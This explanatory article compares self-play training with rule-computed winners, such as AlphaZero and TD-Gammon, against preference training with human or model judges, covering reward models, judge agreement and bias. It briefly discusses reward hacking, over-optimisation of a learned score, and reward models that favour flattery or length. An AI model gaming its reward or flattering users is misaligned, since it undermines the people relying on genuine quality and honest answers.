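# Self-play with an automatic winner compared with human-judged preference training for language models

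## Two ways to decide who won

Self-play is a form of machine learning in which a program improves by competing against copies of itself. Its best-known successes are in chess, shogi and Go, where the rules determine who won. Preference training, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn language models into chat assistants. People, or models built to imitate them, judge which of two answers is better, and the language model learns to give answers like the preferred ones. Both methods depend on deciding which side did better, but self-play uses the rules of the game and preference training uses human or imitated human judgment. A separate difference, easily confused with this one, is that a chess program in self-play has an opponent, while a chat model in ordinary preference training does not.

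### One game of noughts and crosses

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward, a number the learner receives after acting. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, the player is a policy, a rule that gives each possible move a probability. On an empty board, an untrained policy might give each of the nine squares a probability of one ninth. Suppose Crosses opens in the centre and Noughts replies in the middle of the top row. Crosses takes the top left corner, threatening the diagonal, and Noughts blocks at the bottom right. Crosses then takes the middle of the left column, which threatens both that column and the middle row. Noughts can block only one of them, and Crosses wins on the seventh move.

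A short program can determine this result by checking the board's eight lines of three. Crosses receives a reward of +1 and Noughts receives −1. In a draw, both would receive 0. An automatic winner is a result computed by fixed rules or code, without a person or learned model deciding it.

The simplest kind of training now raises the probability of each of Crosses' four moves in the position where it was played, and lowers the probability of each of Noughts' three. This is crude because the reward carries no information about which move mattered. Noughts lost the game with its first reply, on an edge, when a corner would have held the draw. Yet the update lowers the probability of its later block just as much, although that block was the only way to avoid losing at once. The difference emerges over many games, because blocking does better on average than the other moves in its position, and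 the edge reply does worse than a corner reply.

Most methods also subtract a baseline, the result expected before play, from the actual result to get the advantage. Crosses moves first and might average +0.3 against an untrained opponent, so a win counts as 0.7 and a draw as −0.3. A draw therefore makes Crosses slightly less likely to repeat its moves.

The example does not specify who plays Noughts. Against a fixed opponent that never blocks, a policy would learn to fill the nearest line and would not need the double threat. In self-play the opponent is a current or earlier copy of the policy, so it gets stronger as the policy improves. Noughts and crosses is also a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Such games have a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Two faultless players of noughts and crosses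 always draw, and neither can do better by playing differently. A policy's distance from faultless play is measured by its exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could win against it. A policy may do well against its own copies and still be highly exploitable if they all overlook the same moves.

### When no rule settles the matter

A language model is a policy too. Its moves are tokens (words or pieces of words), and a finished answer corresponds to a finished game, but it is harder to decide which answer wins. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress first and then suggests a single practice run. Most readers will prefer one, but there is no rule that determines the winner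 as there is in a board game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that success is hard to define formally in many applications. RLHF therefore uses human feedback to define the objective.

The standard pipeline starts from a pretrained model, which can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers and the model trains to imitate them. Next, people compare the model's answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, trains on these comparisons to score answers in a way that predicts the judges' preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to raise its score. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those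 of a reference model, often the SFT model. They need some restraint because, as Lambert stresses, the score is at best a proxy for what people want. Raising the score without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking.

The modern form of this method predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. The learner needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to reward every action, so a reward model learned from the comparisons and supplied the rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which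 had no obvious reward formula. The researchers likened the reward model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, because the difference between two clips' scores predicts how often a person will choose one over the other. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups had independently introduced the underlying idea in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement learning, and the name RLHF came later.

OpenAI applied the method to general instruction-following with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations and 33,000 for the comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the reward model alone judged the answers in that stage. Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter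 InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. This evaluation used the same kind of human judgment as the training, though contractors who had supplied no training data showed much the same preference. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general.

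### Preference training in 2026

RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a finished product. Lambert (2026), in the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training. RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verifier, an automatic check of one answer. For a mathematics problem, the verifier can compare the model's final answer with the known one, and for a program it can run unit tests. The model receives a reward only if the answer passes.

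Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning, once a small final step in training, now uses more compute overall than pretraining. The lecture reproduces figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026 (the later quarters are estimates). These figures do not separate verified rewards from judged ones. Published training recipes give a better idea of that split, at least for open models.

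Some developers skip preference training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could unambiguously check the answer to every training prompt, so a reward model would only have added noise. Others leave preference training until the end. The recipe in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) starts with mathematics, puzzles and code and finishes with a short RLHF phase aimed at chat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, offers a rule of thumb that fits both choices: preference tuning works well for shaping taste but poorly for correctness.

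Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon give the fullest account of the ordering in *Rufus-Air*. They trained one model through eight successive stages, with RLHF last, reasoning that a learned reward is easier to game than a test and that a late stage limits how long the policy can exploit it. The order depended on how easily a policy could game the reward, not simply on whether a program or a model produced it. Their instruction-following stage used a language model instead of a human as the judge, but still ran early because they saw little room for gaming there.

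The final RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a test of hard open-ended prompts from 83% to 89%, and on creative writing from 39% to 53%. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests the team tracked during the stage moved by at most 1.3 points. This roughly fits the rule of thumb, though an LLM judge also decided the win rates.

Human feedback has also come to involve people less directly. Chang and colleagues collected no new human judgements for their RLHF stage and took their scores from a public reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek went further and dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The model being trained grades the answers itself using written rubrics, and needs only a small set of human annotations. Researchers call training on an LLM judge's verdicts reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). This section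 groups LLM judges with human judges, without assuming they are equally good, because both assess quality where no rule settles the question.

### Opponent and verdict

Two questions are enough to sort these methods. The first is whether the policy faces an opponent. The second is whether the winner is computed by a fixed rule or judged by a person or a model.

| | Automatic verdict: rules or code | Judged verdict: people, a reward model or an LLM judge |
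|---|---|---|
| **Opponent** | AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go | Debate; preference games |
| **No opponent** | RLVR, for example mathematics training with answer checking | Ordinary RLHF |

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that started with random play, knowing only the rules. It trained on games against itself, which the rules scored as −1, 0 or +1, and within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go. The methods in the cell to its right also use a contest, but a judge decides who wins. In debate, two copies of a model argue before the judge. In a preference game, two policies answer the same prompt, and the answer the judge prefers wins.

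Ordinary RLHF belongs in the bottom row even though its data consist of comparisons between two answers, because those comparisons are used to build the reward model. During policy training, each answer gets its own score, and no rival is trying to beat it. Similarly, a popular family of algorithms samples several answers to one prompt and measures each against the rest of the group. The group supplies a baseline, but one answer cannot block or refute another the way Noughts could block Crosses.

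A reward model runs without human help, just as a unit test does, but it still counts as human judgment here because it estimates a person's opinion of the answer. A unit test applies a fixed rule instead. That rule may not capture what its designers wanted, so an automatic verdict can still be wrong.

The link between the two cells in the top row is unusually direct. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models by self-play in a zero-sum debate, with a human deciding which side gave the most true and useful information. They illustrated the idea with Go. A person much weaker than AlphaZero cannot tell whether a move it proposes is good. But that person can ask a second copy for the best reply, ask the first copy to answer that reply, and continue until the game is over, when even a novice can count the score. They remarked that AlphaZero amounts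 to their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge.

Irving and colleagues argued that this gives confidence that debate can reach superhuman performance. The analogy supports part of that hope, because it shows that a weak judge can supervise a strong player when the judge can assess the final result. It cannot show that a judge can assess the result of an argument about medicine or law. The final count in Go is exact, so two novices who count properly will agree on it, but two people who have heard the same debate may disagree about who won.

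In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) argue that self-play could take AlphaZero past every human player because it is computationally easy to verify who has won a finished game of Go. No human could have told AlphaZero which move to make next, but the training method only requires that scoring a game be easier than playing it well. They contrast this with a language model that drafts a law or a contract. The meaning of such a text depends on human judgement, and a misplaced comma can cost millions. An expert would have to read the entire document carefully to label one training example, which is far too expensive to do at scale.

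Easy scoring is surely not the whole explanation of AlphaZero's success. Noughts and crosses is just as easy to score, and so is a mathematics problem with a known answer, which involves no opponent. The usual comparison, between AlphaZero and a chat model trained with RLHF, cannot separate the effect of the opponent from that of the verdict, because the two methods sit diagonally across the table and differ in both. A cleaner comparison stays within one row, setting AlphaZero beside debate or answer-checked training beside ordinary RLHF, so that only the source of the verdict changes.

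## What a rule's verdict and a human verdict contain

The rule that settled the game of noughts and crosses is a function that maps a finished board to a win, a draw or a loss for Crosses. Legal play can end in 958 different boards, and checking the same eight lines gives the right result for all of them. Chess has too many final positions to list, but checkmate has an exact definition, so a program that applies it correctly is as reliable on a new position as on a famous one. Once somebody has written the rule, each verdict takes a tiny fraction of a second.

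The verdict contains very little information, though. A result with three possible values carries at most 1.58 bits (one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question), whether the game lasted seven moves or two hundred. It also doesn't identify which move mattered, so a learner needs a great many games. This is practical only because each verdict takes so little computation.

Automatic checks for language models have the same limitation. They usually cover only the final answer because, as Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, developers lacked a reliable way to assess the individual steps of a written solution. A game needs one rule for all its positions, but this kind of verifier needs a reference answer for every question, in a form a program can match. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a collection of real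 exam questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, compared with 45.4% of questions from a wider range of subjects. A rule without faults gives an exact verdict on the questions it applies to and no usable verdict on the rest.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn a judge's comparisons into the scores that reinforcement learning needs, developers fit a statistical model of how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score and assumes that a judge's choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

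P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With equal scores the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is one point ahead, 88% at two points and 95% at three. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

Developers usually build the reward model that produces these scores, as Lambert explains, by taking a language model and adding a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. The training loss for one comparison is

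loss = −ln σ(c − r),

where c is the score of the chosen answer and r the score of the rejected one. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the verdict that actually occurred. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.31 if the chosen answer is one point ahead and 1.31 if it is one point behind. Training pushes c up and r down, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the opposite verdict. That is 0.27 when the chosen answer was already a point ahead and 0.73 when it was a point behind, so surprising verdicts change the scores most.

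Kaufmann and colleagues interpret the formula as a model of noisy choice, in which the judge perceives each answer's value with some random error and picks whichever seems better. Some versions multiply the scores by a rationality coefficient. When the coefficient is zero, the judge picks at random, and when it is high, the judge almost always picks the answer with the higher score. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues allowed for error more crudely by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, however large the difference in scores.

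The model can estimate how much better one answer is than another only if judges disagree. If 73 out of 100 judges prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap in score is about one point. If all 100 prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the data put no upper limit on how much better A is. The model also puts every answer on one scale, so it cannot represent a preference cycle, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

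A more serious problem is that the loss depends only on answers that somebody compared. For any other answer, the score is the network's extrapolation. Suppose the longer answer usually won in the training data because it was more thorough. If the data contain few long answers full of padding, a network that simply measures length will have almost as low a loss as one that recognises thoroughness. The two networks would score padded answers differently, which starts to matter when the policy changes and produces many of them.

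Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive an upper limit on this error. The reward model's average error on the policy's current answers is at most its root-mean-square error on the training distribution multiplied by a coverage coefficient, √(1 + χ²). The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the current answers have moved from the training answers. If the two distributions are the same, the coefficient is 1. If padded answers made up 1% of the training data and the policy now writes them half the time, the coefficient is about 5, so an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could grow to 0.25.

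That is a worst case, and the real error may be much smaller. But the theorem gives no limit on the error for a kind of answer that was absent from the training data. A KL penalty helps by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. If the penalty is too weak, the policy can over-optimise, meaning that its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. The rule for checkmate needs no coverage coefficient, because nobody fitted it to examples.

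### How often judges agree

People do not always judge the same answers the same way twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. When their original preference was slight, they repeated it 58.6% of the time.

How much people agree with one another depends heavily on what they are judging. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked research reports written by AI systems. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. *MeditronFO* (2026) uses 29,511 judgements of whether medical answers met particular criteria, each labelled by two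 to five physicians. All four papers also measured how well a language model matched the human judges.

| Material | Measure | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Same verdict | 71% | 66% |
| Research reports (Hwang and colleagues) | Same verdict, with ties as a third option | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Research ideas (*InsightPro*) | Correlation of scores | 0.57 | 0.59 |
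| Medical answers (*MeditronFO*) | Macro F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |

The rows are not directly comparable with each other. In the 55.0% figure, a case where only one expert declared a tie counts as a disagreement, and giving those cases half credit raises the figure to 82.9%. Hwang and colleagues also found that agreement rises when the systems differ more clearly in quality. Within each row, however, the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

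Published datasets can look far more consistent. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That figure describes the data after the researchers had collected three to five judgements of each comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if even those differed widely.

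Ordinary annotators and experts can differ too, although the evidence here comes mostly from labelling tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from a German-language study of hate speech on TikTok and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them. The expert's kappa was 0.73 with the majority but averaged 0.65 with individual annotators, which suggests that voting removed some individual mistakes. Empathy seems harder to judge. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations where experts considered the replies dismissive.

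LLM judges may be closer to trained readers than crowd workers are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used text-coding tasks from 14 papers, and in 11 of them LLMs were closer than crowd workers to the human coders. When Hwang and colleagues gave experts questions near their own field, the automated score matched 65.0% of their preferences, but the match fell to 57.3% when the experts wrote questions on topics they knew intimately. The samples are small (60 and 75 pairs), but the results fit the idea that an LLM judge imitates a well-informed general reader better than a specialist.

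### Random and systematic error

An agreement figure does not measure how much harm the errors do. Suppose answer A is short and correct, answer B is longer and slightly worse, and 60% of careful judges would prefer A. If each vote for A counts as +1 and each vote for B as −1, the average verdict is +0.2. After about 100 comparisons, this average is twice its standard error, a common threshold for distinguishing a real difference from chance.

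If slips and inattention flip 25% of the verdicts at random, A keeps three quarters of its 60% and gains a quarter of B's 40%, for a total of 55%. The average verdict halves to +0.1. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, reaching the same confidence takes four times as many, or about 400. A is still ahead, and would be at any flip rate below 50%.

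The loss can also be expressed in bits. A verdict that would have settled an evenly balanced question carries 1 bit if nobody makes mistakes. With 25% random flips it carries

1 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.19 bits.

A rate of 25% is plausible. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a popular dataset from Anthropic, above 25%. If every comparison had a right answer and all errors were independent, two judges who each erred 25% of the time would agree on 62.5% of comparisons. People agreed with their own earlier judgments 68% of the time, which would correspond to an error rate of 20% under the same assumptions.

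The fourfold figure also has some support in theory. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their bound on the policy's shortfall grows in proportion to

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n),

where ε is the flip rate, d the number of policy parameters and n the number of comparisons. Setting ε to 0.25 doubles the first factor, and four times as many comparisons cancel the increase. The proof assumes a simplified policy, a known flip rate and a loss function that corrects for the flips. Ordinary DPO, without the correction, did much worse in their experiments when noise was high. Im and Li's analysis is more encouraging about standard losses, at least when the preferred and rejected answers are easy to tell apart and the data are plentiful. For less distinct answers,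 the number of comparisons needed rises sharply.

Random error therefore depends largely on how much is spent on labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI label less than one cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label. Much of the human cost is reading time. The contractors who compared robot clips for Christiano and colleagues needed only a few seconds. The professional annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Hwang and colleagues' experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on three reports at $31 an hour, or roughly $8 for each pair. The comparisons in *GDPval* took over an hour on average. By contrast, checking for checkmate takes the same amount of computation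 however long the chess game was.

More comparisons do not correct an error that all the judges share. If A and B are compared again without random flips, but a taste for long answers lowers A's share of the votes by 15 percentage points, 45% of judges prefer A and the average verdict is −0.1. After 100 comparisons the result is unclear. After 400, B wrongly leads by two standard errors, and after 10,000 it leads by ten. The Bradley–Terry gap settles at about −0.2, whereas the careful judges' votes would have put it at +0.4. Measuring agreement between judges will not reveal the problem either, because two judges with the same taste for length tend to agree.

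There is good evidence that human judges have such tastes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which people favoured longer answers, and in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Developers cannot simply remove the effect of length, because some prompts call for a long answer. In one study, two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on such prompts.

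The evidence that human judges favour flattery is weaker than it first appears. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets and found the preferred answers only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure towards flattery seems to arise only in some settings, depending on the topic and how the annotators worked.

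Detecting a shared error requires a standard outside the judgements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses factual questions with known answers, adds a mistaken belief to the user's prompt, and compares the reward model's scores for replies that agree with the mistake and replies that correct it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates several suspect features of answers by experiment and finds that preference models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Those tests target known weaknesses, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary use, but the result shows that a reward model can add its own biases to those of its judges.

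The distinction matters more with LLM judges. *TaP* (2025) compared annotators on 300 pairs of answers and found that people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and LLMs more than 90%. The LLMs therefore have less random error to average out, but they probably share many of their mistakes. One known example is a preference for their own answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. The evidence on length suggests that human data are more biased than this rule implies.

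### Judgements without a rule

Human judges can assess qualities that no program can easily verify. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, which depends on creativity, pace and plot. Whether advice is helpful, or its tone suits a frightened user, is similarly hard to verify. People can also add to a rule where one exists. Unit tests can show that a program works, but Wang and colleagues also asked their annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. The professionals in *GDPval* often considered structure, formatting and relevance as well as correctness. In all these cases, judges only have to recognise the better of two answers, without writing an ideal one or defining what makes an answer good.

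A human verdict can also contain more than a choice. Wang and colleagues' annotators rated the strength of their preference on a six-step scale and gave their reasons in a sentence or two. The basic Bradley–Terry loss uses only the choice, which, like the result of a game, doesn't show why one side won.

Judges sometimes disagree because they value different qualities, not because one of them is wrong. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall rankings of research reports with the same expert's ratings of particular qualities. One expert's preferences followed relevance and completeness most closely, while another put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims. Both are reasonable ways to judge a report. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two ways to handle such differences. One is to learn a separate reward function for each person, and the other, which is more common,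 is to learn a single function for the group's average preference. If 60% of judges want blunt advice and 40% want gentle advice, a single function scores blunt advice higher, and a policy that maximises that score will give everyone blunt advice. Chess doesn't have this problem because both players accept the same definition of winning before they start.

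## The self-play training loop when rules decide

When fixed rules settle every result, a program can play and score millions of games against itself without human supervision. In each round of training, the current policy chooses the moves for both sides until the game ends. A short program then applies the rules to the final position and gives each side its reward. Next, the learning algorithm makes each side's moves more or less likely, depending on that side's reward. The updated policy then plays both sides in the next batch of games, so the opponent has improved exactly as much as the learner.

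In a zero-sum game the two rewards are equal and opposite, and one network learns from both. They usually don't cancel out, because the two sides chose their moves in different positions. In noughts and crosses, if Crosses opens in the centre, Noughts replies on an edge and Crosses wins, the network can become more likely to make that opening and less likely to make that reply. The rewards cancel if the same output gets credit for both sides, which can happen in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where both players face the same choice. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves this for a popular algorithm that compares several sampled answers with their group's average. If each answer enters the group twice, once as each player, its two advantages (its scores relative to that average) sum to exactly zero and the policy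 learns nothing about the game.

### One result, many moves

The temporal credit assignment problem is the task of working out which moves deserve credit for a result. The simple update in noughts and crosses handles it by averaging over many games. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, used a more efficient method.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that estimates the outcome from any position. To choose a move for either side, the program scores the position after each legal move and picks the best. It learns by comparing successive estimates. If Y(t) is the estimate at time t, the network's weights w change by

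α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

Here α is a small learning rate, and ∇Y(k) is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate for position k fastest. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

Suppose the network gives White a 50%, 60% and 30% chance of winning in three successive positions, and White then loses. If λ is 1, every estimate moves towards the final result of 0, so the errors are −0.5, −0.6 and −0.3. If λ is 0, each estimate moves towards the next one, and the last moves towards the result, so the errors are +0.1, −0.3 and −0.3. The first estimate then rises slightly even though White lost, because the network rated the next position higher.

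TD-Gammon's network started with random weights, so its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in human games. It learned elementary tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had trained on expert games. When Tesauro gave TD-Gammon the same hand-designed features as Neurogammon, it became much stronger than Neurogammon, so the features alone cannot explain its advantage.

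In 1991 TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against leading human players. A later version, with more training and a short look-ahead search, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. For 30 years experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a piece to an exposed but promising point, and a program that imitated their games would have learned to do the same. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, which top players came to adopt almost universally.

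Tesauro suspected that the dice had helped by forcing the program into varied positions. In a game without chance, self-play might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks sound when played against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in draughts and Go. Tesauro suggested adding randomness, for example by varying the starting position or choosing some moves at random.

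### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. This DeepMind program was given only the rules of Go and began with random play. Its network takes in the board and recent moves, and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

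The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by playing out parts of the game in simulation. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached after that move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high P but shrinks as N grows. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes this estimate in the averages for the moves that led there.

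AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before each move. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search tries the first move 400 times, the second 1,120 times and the third 80 times, because the positions that follow the second move look better. The network is then trained to match these shares of the simulations, 25%, 70% and 5%, because the search's probabilities are usually much better than the network's own. This training strengthens the network, which improves later searches and the targets they produce.

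The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the final result for the player to move, π the search's probability for each move and θ the network's weights. If the network estimated 0.2 and that player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second term is 1.09 in the example above, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network matched the search. The third term, with a small constant c of its own, discourages large weights.

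The result z appears only in the term for the value estimate, so AlphaGo Zero does not directly reward every move by the winner and penalise every move by the loser. A sound defensive move in a lost game can become more likely if the search gave it a higher probability. Results influence the moves indirectly, by training the value estimates that guide the search, which in turn supplies the training targets for the moves. Besides scoring the finished game, the rules let the search generate legal positions and score any simulation that reaches the end.

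To vary its games, the program chose each of the first 30 moves at random, with probabilities proportional to how often the search had visited each move. It also mixed 25% random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. A new version of the network could generate training games only after it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far. If the two versions were equally strong, the new one would score that high by luck only about once in 50 tests.

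DeepMind's first training run for AlphaGo Zero lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run used a larger network and produced 29 million games over 40 days. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and hand-designed features.

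Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to predict expert human moves. It predicted them better than the self-trained network did, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the system's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. The experiment supports this as far as imitating human moves is concerned, but it does not isolate the effect of playing against itself, because the self-play network also learned from search. Search also made the program much stronger during play. The full program was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, while its network alone was rated 3,055.

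AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi later that year. Silver and colleagues explain that it estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because those games can end in draws. It also dropped the 400-game test and always generated games with the latest network. The team trained a separate network for each game, using the same settings except for the scale of the exploration noise.

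| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were leading conventional programs. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero's network focused its search on more promising moves.

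The final results contain very little of the information in this training. Each game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, which is at most 1.58 bits, so the results of all 44 million chess games would fit into nine megabytes. Choosing the moves took far more computation than scoring the games. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move and used 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips to generate the games.

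### Language models playing games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, applied the loop to language models to test whether playing simple games would improve their reasoning outside those games. The models trained on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. In Kuhn poker, each player receives one of three cards (a jack, a queen and a king) and can bet, call or fold, so good play involves some bluffing. In the negotiation game, the players trade resources that they value differently. A trade can benefit both of them, but the training reward still counts one player's win as the other's loss.

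A single model plays both sides, and its prompt specifies which side it is playing. At each turn it reads a description of the game, writes out its reasoning and gives a move. When the game ends, a program awards +1, 0 or −1. SPIRAL has no tree search to supply better moves, so it uses the simpler method from the noughts and crosses example. Training makes every token a player wrote, including the reasoning, more or less likely based on the same final result.

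The policy gradient, which gives the direction of the update, is the average over many games of

Σ A(G,p) × ∇ ln π(y | s, p, G),

summed over every turn by both players. In this expression π(y | s, p, G) is the probability that the policy gives response y in situation s, when it plays role p in game G. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the response more likely. A positive advantage A moves the policy in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way.

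### A baseline for each role

To calculate the advantage, Liu and colleagues subtract a separate baseline for each game and role:

A(G,p) = R(p) − b(G,p),

where R(p) is the player's final reward. The baseline b is a running average of past rewards. After each game it keeps 95% of its old value and takes 5% from the new result.

If the first player in noughts and crosses averages +0.3, as in the earlier example, the second player must average −0.3. The same three results then have different advantages for the two roles:

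| Result | First player's advantage | Second player's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 | −1 + 0.3 = −0.7 |
| Draw | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0 + 0.3 = +0.3 |
| Second player wins | −1 − 0.3 = −1.3 | 1 + 0.3 = +1.3 |

A draw now makes the second player's moves more likely and the first player's less likely. One baseline shared by both roles would not help, because the two rewards sum to zero in every game. Their average is therefore always zero, and a draw would not make either player's moves more or less likely. The published algorithm updates the baseline before subtracting it, which makes every advantage 5% smaller.

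The advantage of a role also changes during training. In SPIRAL's self-play games, the first player's win rate was 42.7% before training and 62.4% at step 400. If draws count as half a win, the first player's expected reward rose from about −0.15 to +0.25. The running average can follow this change, whereas a fixed correction for moving first would soon be wrong.

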